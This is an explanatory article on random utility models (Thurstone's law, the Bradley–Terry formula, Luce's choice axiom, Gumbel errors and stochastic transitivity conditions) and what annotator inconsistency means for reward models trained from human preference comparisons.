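# Random utility models and the Bradley–Terry noise assumption in reward learning

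## Inconsistent choices and the idea of a hidden utility

A random utility model describes mathematically how people choose when they do not choose the same way every time. Each option has a utility, a number that varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the option with the highest utility at that moment. The best-known versions, which go back to Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, and Luce, also assume that each option has one fixed utility and that the variation is random error around it. Chatbot developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry version to turn people's judgments of replies into a score, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. How far they can trust that score depends a good deal on whether the inconsistency in the judgments really is error.

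Suppose an annotator reads a batch of user questions, each with two chatbot replies, and marks the reply she prefers. Three days later she judges the same batch again without seeing her earlier answers. Most of her answers match, but quite a few conflict. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a real exercise of this kind, in which ten annotators judged identical questions and replies again after three days. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the more widely used datasets rarely include repeat ratings of the same reply by the same person, so such conflicts mostly go undetected.

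### Four kinds of inconsistency

An annotator compared the same two chatbot replies about why bread goes stale on Monday and again on Thursday. Both replies were correct and differed little, except that one ended with a storage tip. She chose that one on Monday and the other on Thursday, although the replies hadn't changed and she had learned nothing about bread in between. A chance reversal like this is a different answer to the same question on another occasion, with no systematic cause. People also reverse much simpler choices. In an example from *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020), someone who broadly prefers apples to bananas sometimes takes the banana. *Stochastic Choice Theory* (Strzalecki, 2025), a textbook on models of this behavior, describes reversals as a substantial share of choices whether minutes or days separate the trials.

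Another user asked whether a landlord could keep a deposit. The batch had three replies to this question, A, B and C, which the annotator saw two at a time. A was the easiest to read and the least accurate, C was the most accurate and the hardest to read, and B fell in between on both counts. She chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. These choices conflict with one another, forming an intransitive cycle. Comparing Monday's answers with Thursday's doesn't reveal the cycle, because she gave the same three answers on both days.

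A fairly sensible rule can lead a person into a cycle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are not perfectly reliable. The employer therefore ignores small gaps in IQ, say up to three points, and in those cases chooses the more experienced applicant. Three applicants might score 120, 122 and 124, with their experience running in the opposite order. The employer prefers the 120 to the 122 and the 122 to the 124 because of experience, but prefers the 124 to the 120 because four points is too much to ignore. The annotator did the same with accuracy and readability. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, explains that cycles in general arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons.

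Someone with transitive preferences could also produce a cycle on a single day by answering carelessly. Researchers distinguish real cycles from accidental ones by repeating the choices. In *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009) gave people the same choices more than once and used the reversals between repeats to estimate an error rate for each choice. A cycle that recurs more often than those error rates can explain is probably real.

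The choice between two options can also depend on the menu, which is the set of options on offer. This is called a menu effect. On Monday, the annotator saw a short reply and a longer one to a question about learning to swim, and she chose the short one. On Thursday, the software added a third reply that went on for pages. The longer of the original two looked about right by comparison, so she chose it.

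Some menu effects are reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket when the only alternative is no dessert, but who would have taken it if there had also been an orange. It also describes a visitor who stays for tea on one visit but leaves on the next, when the host offers a choice between tea and cocaine. The visitor has learned something about the host from the extra option, so tea at that house is no longer quite the same thing.

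The remaining conflicts in the annotator's batch came from differences in wording and in the order of the replies. In one comparison, a user was considering an operation. The text on the screen gave its survival rate as 90 percent on Monday and its death rate as 10 percent on Thursday, which is the same fact. The annotator preferred the encouraging reply on Monday and the cautious one on Thursday. In another comparison, the software swapped the left and right replies between the two days, and she chose the left-hand reply both times.

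In a record of clicks, an effect of wording looks the same as a chance reversal, because both appear as two conflicting answers. But a wording effect has a consistent direction. If the annotator answered the operation question many times, she would choose the encouraging reply more often under the survival wording than under the mortality wording. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose separate checks that repeat the same item at different times, the same content in different words, and the same replies in a different order. Without those repeats, researchers can't tell which kind of conflict a dataset contains.

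### Preference, utility and transitivity

A utility is the usual candidate explanation for the annotator's answers, and it is built out of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It belongs to someone and compares one thing with another, so "this reply is good" is not a preference. People can also be indifferent between two things. Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

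A utility function gives each option a number, so that the preferred option always has the larger one and options between which the person is indifferent have the same one. In this simple form the numbers carry an order and nothing else: 3, 2 and 1 would do as well as 100, 7 and 0. They are not amounts of pleasure, although earlier economists did think of utility in that way. (The Bradley–Terry model asks more of its numbers, because there the size of the gap matters as well.)

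A single utility function requires transitive preferences because it assigns each option a number, and if A's number is larger than B's and B's is larger than C's, then A's must be larger than C's. No choice of numbers can represent the annotator's three answers about the deposit, because A's number would have to be larger than itself. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared this with length, noting that it would be hard to say what a measurement in meters meant if "longer than" were not transitive. Conversely, if someone can compare every pair in a finite set of options and their comparisons are transitive, they have a utility function. This standard theorem appears in the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*.

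The most famous argument that people *ought* to have transitive preferences is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. She will pay ten cents to swap A for C, ten more to swap C for B, and ten more to swap B for A, which leaves her with her original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that however much she has already paid, she will still pay something for each swap, and not everyone accepts this. The mathematical result doesn't depend on that assumption, because no utility function can represent cyclic preferences, whether or not they harm her.

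Under a strict reading of the definition, a person would also have no utility if she chose the stale-bread reply with the storage tip on Monday and the other reply on Thursday, because the reply with the tip would need the larger number on one day and the smaller number on the other. Tversky avoids this problem by considering how often a person chooses an option instead of what she chose on one occasion. A choice probability is the proportion of times a person chooses an option from a given menu when she faces the same choice many times, and p(a,b) is the probability of choosing a over b. If the annotator would choose the reply with the tip seven times in ten, then she prefers it under this definition.

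On the noise reading, inconsistent choices are random error around a fixed utility, which makes the utility hidden in a fairly strong sense. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about what a preference is. Some, following Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal, think it is only a pattern in what someone chooses, while others think it is a state of mind from which choices follow. The idea of error fits the second view much better, because a choice can be mistaken only if there is something apart from the choice for it to get wrong.

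A seven-out-of-ten split could also arise without any error. The annotator's taste might shift a little with her mood, so that she sincerely prefers the tip on most days and finds it annoying on the rest. Or she might have had no view about the two replies until she was asked, and then formed one on the spot from whatever caught her eye.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method that turns answers like hers into chatbot behavior. Annotators first compare replies to the same prompt. Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, that the method uses comparisons because people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Engineers then train a reward model, a network that gives each reply a single score, to predict which reply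 the annotators chose. The Bradley–Terry model relates the scores to the choices. Finally, the engineers train the chatbot itself, called the policy, to write replies that get high scores from the reward model. Some interfaces let annotators say how much better a reply is or declare a tie, and image generators often have people pick one picture from several. But according to Lambert, almost everyone in practice reduces the comparisons to a chosen reply and a rejected one.

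People who build reward models know that human judgments do not fit this scheme neatly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, acknowledges that human preferences are often intransitive and depend on context. It still uses a Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to messy comparisons, alongside a procedure for finding and correcting the inconsistent ones. The usual justification for a single score is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which derives a utility function from a few axioms, including transitivity. Lambert thinks essentially none of those axioms hold in RLHF. Ghafouri and colleagues, however, think annotators plausibly do have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than the other, and that disagreement in those cases is mostly random error.

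These positions are closer than they seem. A false assumption can still be a useful approximation, so listing the axioms that choices violate doesn't show how much the violations matter. It is more useful to ask which inconsistencies can be modeled as error around a fixed utility, and what happens when a model with one score per reply is fitted to the rest.

A model *absorbs* an inconsistency if, given enough data, the fitted scores still order the options correctly, with the option the annotator chooses more often scoring higher. In the stale bread example, if she chooses the reply with the tip seven times in ten, a handful of answers may well favor the other reply. Over several hundred answers, though, she will almost certainly choose the reply with the tip more often, and it will get the higher score. The deposit question has no such order, and more data won't produce one.

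A model *misreads* an inconsistency if it records it as something else. Suppose the annotator repeats her cycle about the deposit every time, and each pair comes up equally often. Each reply then wins one of its two pairings and loses the other, so the three fitted scores come out equal. Anyone reading those scores would conclude that she is indifferent between the replies, when she had a firm preference in every pair. A model can also record an inconsistency as quality. If the software always puts one chatbot's replies on the left, and she leans toward the left, those replies earn higher scores than they should. More comparisons with the same layout would only make the inflated scores look more certain.

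## How Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and Luce put error around a fixed utility

If an annotator picks one reply over another seven times in ten, the result is a frequency, but a reward model needs a score for each reply. Turning the frequency into scores requires some explanation of the three contrary answers. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published the classic account in 1927. He supposed that a judge's impression of a thing varies from one look to the next. Two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, reached almost the same predictions in 1952 while working on taste tests. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived Bradley and Terry's formula from a rule about menus of different sizes. Neither of these later models began with an error term, but other researchers worked out what kind of error would produce them.

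### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. A judge can say which of two specimens is better, but she doesn't always give the same answer about the same pair. Thurstone reasoned that since the specimens hadn't changed, what they evoked in the judge must have.

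Thurstone described a judgment in three steps. First, each specimen evokes an impression of some degree of excellence. He called this the discriminal process and declined to say whether it was mental, neural, chemical or electrical. The impression varies between occasions around a most common value, which is the specimen's scale value, S. The spread of impressions, which he measured by the standard deviation, σ, is wider for more ambiguous specimens. Second, a comparison evokes two impressions, one for each specimen. Third, the judge picks the specimen whose impression is higher at that moment. The better specimen therefore sometimes loses, when it seems worse than usual or its rival seems better than usual.

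Thurstone took both impressions, and the difference between them, to follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The chance that specimen 1 beats specimen 2 is then the chance that the difference is above zero:

p(1,2) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) )

Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability: Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(0.67) is about 0.75 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference. Thurstone was after the scale values, so he wrote the law the other way round:

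S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed proportion, so it is 0 for an even split and 0.67 for 75 percent.

The remaining symbol, r, is the correlation between the two impressions. A judge in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes r positive. A very good specimen can instead make the one beside it look worse, which makes r negative. Thurstone thought this contrast effect was strong for lifted weights and shades of gray but slight for anything as complicated as handwriting.

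Nobody can solve the law in this full form, because every pair brings its own unknown correlation and the unknowns always outnumber the observed proportions. Thurstone therefore set out five cases. In Case I, one judge repeats every comparison many times and r is the same for every pair. For n specimens that leaves 2n − 1 unknowns against n(n − 1)/2 proportions, so a solution needs at least five specimens. Case II applies the same equation to a group of people who each judge every pair once. Case III sets r to zero. Case IV adds that the spreads are not very different, which makes the arithmetic much easier, and Thurstone expected it to prove the most useful. Case V makes all the spreads equal. With σ as the unit of measurement, the law shrinks to

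S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂

or, equivalently, p(1,2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂)/√2). This is an independent-noise model: each option has one fixed utility, and the errors are independent draws from the same distribution.

Thurstone recommended Case V for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal spreads without a test. He later described a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*. The choice can matter a good deal. Suppose reply A is plain and has a spread of 1, while reply B is a long technical answer that strikes the annotator very differently from day to day and has a spread of 3. A's scale value is higher by 1. Under Case III she picks A about 62 percent of the time, because Φ(1/√10) is 0.62. An analyst who applied Case V to that 62 percent, with both spreads set to 1, would put the gap at 0.45, less than half its real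 size. He would still rank A above B, but he would mistake the variation in her reaction to B for closeness in quality.

Thurstone called the psychological scale an artificial construct and said he had no idea what physical reality it might have, so he should not be read as believing in a true value hidden in the judge's head. He defined the scale as the spacing of the specimens that makes impressions follow a bell curve, and did not claim to have discovered that they do. Data could still contradict this definition, because a spacing that gives a bell curve for one specimen should also give one for its neighbors.

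### Bradley and Terry's formula

Bradley and Terry approached comparisons through food. Tasters tire quickly, so it is easier to serve them two samples at a time, and there is no instrument for measuring how good something tastes. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explained, he and Terry gave each sample i a number πᵢ, its worth, and proposed that

p(i,j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A sample with a worth of 3 beats one with a worth of 1 three times in four. Multiplying every worth by the same number doesn't change the odds of winning, so Bradley and Terry made the worths add up to 1. Their reasoning did not involve impressions or random errors. Bradley described it as a heuristic extension of the mathematics of coin tossing from two options to many. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo seems to have proposed the same formula earlier, in 1929, for chess players.

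The formula looks more like Thurstone's when logarithms replace the worths. If uᵢ is the natural logarithm of πᵢ, then

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

This is the logistic function of the difference between two scores, and reward models use this form. As in Case V, the probability depends only on that difference, and equal scores give each option a probability of one half.

Bradley illustrated the fitting with a taste test that made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. Version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 tastings, version 3 in 46 of 63, and version 4 in 47 of 58. Version 3 beat version 1 in 39 of 54, and version 4 beat version 1 in 34 of 57. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4.

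To fit the model, Bradley looked for the worths that make the observed results most probable. At these worths, each version's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. He started with equal worths, adjusted them over several rounds, and arrived at 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14 for versions 1 to 4. These worths predict 116 wins for version 2 over version 1 and 44 over version 3. The tasters gave it 112 and 46. A statistical test gave no reason to doubt the model. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4, but the worths predict that version 3 should win about 62 percent of the time, because 0.23/(0.23 + 0.14) is 0.62.

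Given how often each pair was compared, the condition depends only on each version's total wins, not on which versions it beat. This is why the annotator's cycle about the deposit produced a three-way tie.

The model can predict the result for an untasted pair because it is so restrictive. Four products form six pairs, and without the model each pair would need its own probability. With it, three numbers are enough, since the four worths sum to 1. The six probabilities must then be consistent with those three numbers. Bradley found that they usually were in food and consumer testing. When they weren't, one or more products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and tasters may have judged those products by it.

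### From frequencies to distances

Suppose an annotator prefers reply A to reply B 75 percent of the time, and B to C 75 percent of the time. In each model, these two frequencies determine the utility gaps between A and B and between B and C, and therefore how often she should prefer A to C.

In Case V, a 75 percent preference corresponds to 0.6745 standard deviations, so each utility gap is 1.4142 × 0.6745, or 0.954. A's utility is therefore 1.908 above C's. Dividing by 1.4142 gives 1.349, and Φ(1.349) is 0.911, so she should prefer A to C about 91 percent of the time.

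The Bradley–Terry calculation is easiest in odds. She prefers A to B at 3 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, so the worths are in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1. She should therefore prefer A to C at 9 to 1, or 90 percent of the time. On the logarithmic scale, each gap between neighbors is log 3, or 1.099, and the two gaps add up to 2.197.

Even an experimenter who knew the two 75 percent figures exactly would need roughly 2,800 comparisons of A with C before the difference between the predictions, 91 and 90 percent, reached two standard errors. Bradley reported that the models gave very similar results on real data too, including a comparison of typewriter carbon papers. The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed a third model in 1969, which predicts 87.5 percent for A against C. According to Yellott's *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977), all three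 models fit Dawkins's own data very well. A good fit to paired comparisons is therefore weak evidence for any particular error distribution.

The models differ more when one option nearly always wins. The table converts frequencies into distances, where one unit is the distance that produces a 75 percent preference.

| How often she prefers the better reply | Distance in Case V | Distance in Bradley–Terry |
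|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 99% | 3.45 | 4.18 |
| 99.9% | 4.58 | 6.29 |

A rise in frequency adds more distance near 100 percent than near 50. Going from 50 to 60 percent adds less than 0.4 of a unit in either model, while going from 90 to 99 percent adds about 1.5 units in Case V and 2.2 in Bradley–Terry. A stray click can therefore matter a lot near the top of the scale. If the annotator chose the better reply 98 times in 100 instead of 99, the Bradley–Terry distance would drop from 4.18 to 3.54. If she chose it every time, the distance would be infinite. Bradley found that if versions 2 and 3 had won every tasting against versions 1 and 4, the fitted worths of versions 1 and 4 would fall to zero.

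These distances measure how reliably someone chooses one option over another, which can differ from how much she cares about the choice. An annotator might always prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to an otherwise identical reply with one, but hardly mind which one the user gets. Either model would place these replies very far apart. She might also find it hard to choose between two pieces of medical advice even though a great deal depends on the choice, and either model would place those close together. Both models measure distance relative to the size of the error, so a pair that produces few reversals gets a large gap whatever the stakes.

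### Luce's choice axiom

Luce, in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, was interested in how choices from a large menu relate to choices from a smaller one. Suppose the annotator sees three replies at once and picks A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. Then the software stops offering C. Under Luce's choice axiom, the ratio of two options' choice probabilities is the same in every menu that contains both. A was twice as likely as B, so it remains twice as likely, and she now picks A two times in three. The usual name for this condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. (It has well-known counterexamples, many of them involving options that closely resemble each other.)

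In symbols, let T be the full set of options, S a smaller menu taken from it, and P_S(i) the probability of choosing i from S. If no option has a probability of 0 or 1, the axiom is

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (the sum of P_T(j) over every j in S)

Luce proved that this is equivalent to choice in proportion to a positive value, and half of the proof is very short. Let v(i) be the probability of choosing i from the full set. In the example the values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, though 6, 3 and 1 would do just as well, because a common factor cancels. Putting v into the equation gives

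P_S(i) = v(i) / (the sum of v(j) over every j in S)

Conversely, if people choose in proportion to v, the ratio of the probability of choosing A to that of choosing B is v(A)/v(B), whatever else is on the menu. For a menu of two, the formula is Bradley and Terry's, with v in place of π.

Luce's axiom is a condition on observable choice frequencies. It doesn't refer to impressions or errors, or specify what v measures. A raffle satisfies the axiom even though the draw involves no preferences. Someone with twice as many tickets as her neighbor is twice as likely to win, however many other people enter.

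The idea that v is a fixed utility with noise around it is an interpretation that researchers, including Luce himself, added to Luce's axiom when they compared his work with Thurstone's. Yellott traces the history. Adams and Messick showed in 1957 that, for pairs, the axiom is equivalent to a Thurstone model in which the *difference* between two errors follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. Luce made the connection too, and printed a table showing that the axiom and Case V give almost identical predictions for pairs. He then asked what distribution the errors themselves must have, and whether any distribution would also work for larger menus. Holman and Marley found one that did, and Luce and Patrick Suppes published their result in 1965.

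### Gumbel errors and Yellott's theorem

Holman and Marley's distribution is the Gumbel, which Yellott calls the double exponential. Engineers use it to model extremes, such as the highest flood of the year. It has a longer tail on the high side. The chance that a Gumbel error is at most x is exp(−e^−x).

One way to see why it works is to imagine that each option has an alarm clock that rings at a random moment, and the annotator takes the option whose clock rings first. At every instant, clock i has a chance of ringing proportional to v(i), however long it has been running. The probability density for clock i ringing first, at time y, is v(i)e^(−v(i)y) multiplied by e^(−v(j)y) for every other clock j. Integrating this over all times gives v(i) divided by the sum of the v's, which is Luce's formula. With values of 9, 3 and 1, the clocks ring first with probabilities 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13.

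Option i's clock rings at time Y/v(i), where Y is a random waiting time with a rate of 1, drawn separately for each option. The option whose clock rings first has the smallest Y/v(i), so it also has the largest v(i)/Y and the largest log v(i) − log Y. Here log v(i) is a fixed utility, and −log Y is a random error that follows the Gumbel distribution. Choosing the option with the highest sum of utility and Gumbel error is therefore the same as choosing the option whose clock rings first.

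For pairs, only the difference between two errors has to be logistic, so distributions other than the Gumbel also work. The simplest alternative is the Gumbel flipped left to right. In terms of the clocks, the annotator now picks the reply whose clock rings last, and each clock's average wait is proportional to v. With the worked example's values of 9, 3 and 1, both rules have her prefer A to B and B to C 75 percent of the time, and A to C 90 percent of the time. When she sees all three replies, the first-ring rule gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08, while the last-ring rule gives 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. The last-ring rule breaks Luce's axiom because it makes A about 17 times as likely as C when all three are shown, but only 9 times as likely when A and C are shown alone.

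Yellott proved that Luce's axiom determines the error distribution, up to a shift and a change of scale, when menus can have more than two options. His result assumes that each option has a fixed utility, that the errors are independent draws from one distribution, and that the chooser takes the option with the highest sum of utility and error. It also assumes that the difference between two errors has a continuous distribution function that is strictly increasing on the whole real line. If such a model is equivalent to Luce's axiom for every menu drawn from a set of three or more options, including the pairs, its errors are Gumbel. McFadden, an economist, independently published a similar result in 1974 with an additional assumption.

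The model and the axiom are equivalent only if they permit exactly the same sets of choice probabilities. Finding one set that satisfies the axiom isn't enough. For instance, if three options have equal utilities, any independent and identically distributed errors give each option a probability of one third, which satisfies Luce's axiom whatever the shape of the error distribution.

The assumption that the errors are independent is just as important. If a good mood adds the same random amount to every option's utility, the ranking stays the same and so does the choice. That amount could have any distribution, so no record of choices could determine the distribution of the total error. Yellott concluded that the error distribution cannot be identified from choices if the errors may be dependent.

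Yellott also conjectured that menus of up to three options would identify any other error distribution in the same way, but later found two models with differently shaped errors that agree on every choice among three objects. The Gumbel result still holds, because its proof relies on a technical property that some other distributions lack. Choices between two options are enough to identify normal errors, because if the difference between two independent errors is normal, each error must be normal too. Thurstone seems to have taken this for granted in 1927, nine years before Harald Cramér proved it.

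Yellott gives an argument for Gumbel errors that doesn't start from Luce's axiom. In his example, someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then chooses from a larger selection with the same number of identical copies of each. She still takes only one drink, so it seems reasonable that her chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent and identically distributed errors, only Gumbel errors guarantee this. The best of ten Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw plus log 10, so with ten copies of everything each drink gains the same amount. The best of ten normal draws has a narrower spread than a single draw, which would make her more likely to choose her favorite drink. However, the argument assumes an independent error for every cup, which is hard to believe when the cups are indistinguishable.

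*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents Bradley–Terry as the special case in which each reply's quality is a random score with a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. This derivation is correct, but most training data for reward models consists of pairs, and we can't tell from pairs alone whether the errors are Gumbel, or whether there are any errors at all.

### What the random term could mean

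The formulas are the same whatever the random term stands for, and researchers have used it for at least three different things.

Thurstone put the error in the chooser's perception. This is natural for lifted weights, because the cylinder has an actual weight that the judge can get wrong, but less natural for likes and dislikes. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone applied Case V to a group of people who each gave only one judgment, and described the spreads as "discriminal errors". Most of the variation in such a study could come from differences between people, and someone who likes the French more than her neighbor does hasn't misperceived the French. Thurstone had warned in 1927 that treating a group like a single judge is safe only if prejudices don't split the group in some curious way, and one would expect such a split over nationality.

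An example in Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper shows how pooling judges' choices can make their disagreement look like random error. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, tasting each pair five times. The first judge chose diet 1 once in ten tastings. The second chose it seven times in ten, more often than either of the others. When Bradley and Terry pooled the results, the diets had 8, 12 and 10 wins, and a test found no clear preference among them. Anyone who saw only the pooled results would think the judges could hardly tell the diets apart, when nearly all of the difference between the diets lay in the judges' disagreement.

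Economists usually attribute the random term to what the observer doesn't know. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden and Charles Manski developed random utility models in which the chooser may know what she wants, while the researcher sees only some of her reasons. A researcher studying commuters might record the fare and journey length but not that one commuter has a bad knee and her bus stop is at the top of a hill. The model predicts that she will take the bus, but she drives, and the difference goes into the error term even though she made no mistake. On this reading, the fixed utility is the part of her utility that the researcher can explain. Better records would make the random part smaller.

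The random term can also represent changes in taste, like the annotator's shifting opinion of the storage tip. Her actual utility on each day is then the total, including the random part, and the fixed part is only the middle of the range in which her tastes vary.

Repeating a question partly helps to separate these possibilities. If the randomness lies entirely in what the researcher can't see, the same person in the same circumstances should give the same answer every time. A reversal is evidence against this explanation unless something unrecorded changed in between, but it could come from either a mistaken impression or a change of taste. To help tell these two apart, one could give the annotator more time, or show her the earlier answer and ask whether she wants to correct it. More care should reduce errors of perception but not necessarily changes of taste, although someone whose tastes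 have changed might also call her earlier answer a mistake.

The reason answers vary affects what a developer gets by training a chatbot on the fitted scores. If an annotator always prefers the tip but slips in three answers out of ten, a chatbot that always includes the tip gives her what she wants. If seven annotators in ten like the tip and three don't, the same chatbot always gives those three the reply they like less. If one annotator's taste changes from day to day, it gives her the reply she likes less on about three days in ten. All three cases can produce the same 70 percent preference for the tip and the same Bradley–Terry scores.

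*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score for each reply with a distribution of possible scores. The paper treats a wide distribution as a sign of uncertainty about an ambiguous comparison, and uses a distribution with several peaks to represent annotators who disagree. More careful judgment might reduce the uncertainty, but it wouldn't necessarily make the annotators agree.

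## Which choice patterns the models allow and which they rule out

The Bradley–Terry model yields scores for almost any set of comparisons, even those of someone with no fixed utility, so testing whether the model could be right requires looking for choice patterns it rules out. The conditions in this section concern choice probabilities, which are long-run frequencies, so a few dozen answers can violate any of them by chance.

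### From exact odds to bare majorities

Bradley–Terry imposes the strictest condition. The odds of choosing a over b are p(a,b)/p(b,a), which in this model is the ratio of the two worths. When the odds for a over b multiply the odds for b over c, the worth of b cancels:

[p(a,b)/p(b,a)] × [p(b,c)/p(c,b)] = p(a,c)/p(c,a)

Two of the frequencies therefore determine the third, just as two preferences of 3 to 1 implied one of 9 to 1 in the earlier example. Conversely, if the rule holds for every three options and no probability is 0 or 1, a Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. To build the model, one can give any one option a worth of 1 and give every other option a worth equal to its odds of being chosen over that one.

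Bradley–Terry allows cycles to occur by chance, but the rule makes both directions equally likely. If the annotator makes the three comparisons independently, she is exactly as likely to choose A over B, B over C and C over A as to choose B over A, C over B and A over C.

Thurstone's Case V already breaks the product rule slightly, since it predicts 91 percent where Bradley–Terry predicts 90. Both models satisfy a looser condition, strong stochastic transitivity:

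if p(a,b) ≥ ½ and p(b,c) ≥ ½, then p(a,c) ≥ the larger of p(a,b) and p(b,c)

In every independent-noise model, whatever the shape of its errors, how often the higher-utility option is chosen depends only on the gap between the two utilities, and a wider gap never lowers that frequency. If A's utility is above B's and B's is above C's, the gap between A and C is at least as wide as either of the other two, so A is chosen over C at least as often as A is chosen over B or B over C.

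Data that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity support giving each reply a single score, but they don't support Bradley–Terry's way of turning scores into probabilities. Tversky and Russo proved in 1969 that a slightly stricter version of the condition holds exactly when each option can be given one score such that the probability of choosing a over b rises with a's score and falls with b's (presented in Ryan's 2019 slides, *Stochastic EU*). The probability doesn't have to depend on the difference between the scores, let alone be a logistic function of it.

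Strong stochastic transitivity can fail when the errors have different spreads, as in Thurstone's Case III. Suppose replies A and B are plain, with scale values of 1.5 and 0.5 and a spread of 1, while reply C is a long technical answer with a scale value of 0 and a spread of 3. The annotator prefers A to B 76 percent of the time and B to C 56 percent of the time, but A to C only 68 percent of the time. The gap in scale value is widest between A and C, but her impression of C varies so much that she picks the better reply less reliably than she does between A and B.

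These frequencies still satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires p(a,c) to be at least the *smaller* of the other two. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) study models in which the choice probability depends on the difference in utility divided by a measure of how different the options are. This measure must behave like a distance, so going directly from a to c is never longer than going through b. They prove that moderate transitivity, with a refinement for ties, is the only testable implication of these models for choices between two options. The class includes nested logit and covariance probit, which economists often use.

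Thurstone's full law has the same form if all the impressions have one joint normal distribution, because the standard deviation of a difference behaves like a distance. It satisfies the condition because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, while the distance between A and C is at most the sum of the other two distances. The ratio of gap to distance for A and C is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios.

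Weak stochastic transitivity looks only at majorities:

if p(a,b) ≥ ½ and p(b,c) ≥ ½, then p(a,c) ≥ ½

For a finite set of options, this condition holds exactly when there is a utility function u such that u(a) ≥ u(b) if and only if p(a,b) ≥ 1/2. This is a minimal version of the noise reading, in which the annotator has a fixed order over the options and departs from it at most half the time on any pair. Within that limit, the error rate can vary from pair to pair in any way, so a preference of 51 percent counts the same as one of 99 percent.

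### The two advisors

Someone with transitive preferences can still violate weak stochastic transitivity. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of Jim, a doctoral student who offers his advisor a choice of two places for each meeting. Over 30 offers of each pair, she chose the alumni center (A) over the business library (B) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Jim wonders whether she is rational and considers switching to Bob's advisor, who, given the same pairs, chose A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent, and A over C 70 percent.

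Jim's advisor always picks the place closest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni center, and her ranking is A, B, C. On Wednesdays she teaches beside the library, and her ranking is B, C, A. On Fridays she teaches across the street from the coffee shop, and her ranking is C, A, B. She therefore prefers A to B on two days out of three, B to C on two, and C to A on two, even though her ranking is transitive every day and she never makes a mistake. Political theorists call this pattern Condorcet's paradox, in which three voters with transitive rankings produce a cyclic majority preference.

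Bob's advisor could not be choosing by distance, or by any other rule that ranks the places on each occasion. If he were, he would rank B above A on 10 percent of occasions and C above B on 10 percent, which leaves at least 80 percent on which he ranks them A, B, C. He would then choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time, but he does so only 70 percent of the time.

The general form of this argument is the triangle inequality:

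p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) ≤ 1

Every random-ordering model satisfies this inequality, because no ranking can put a above b, b above c and c above a. Jim's advisor satisfies it, since the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, but Bob's advisor violates it, since the left side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. The reverse is true of weak stochastic transitivity, which Jim's advisor violates and Bob's satisfies.

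The next table shows how often someone has to choose a over c under each condition, given how often she chooses a over b and b over c.

| Condition | Required p(a,c) | If the other two are 90% | If the other two are 67% | Models that imply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule for odds | Fixed by multiplying the odds | Exactly 98.8% | Exactly 80% | Bradley–Terry, Luce |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of the two | 90% or more | 67% or more | All independent-noise models |
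| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of the two | 90% or more | 67% or more | Thurstone's full law, nested logit |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half | 50% or more | 50% or more | A fixed ranking with errors on at most half the choices |
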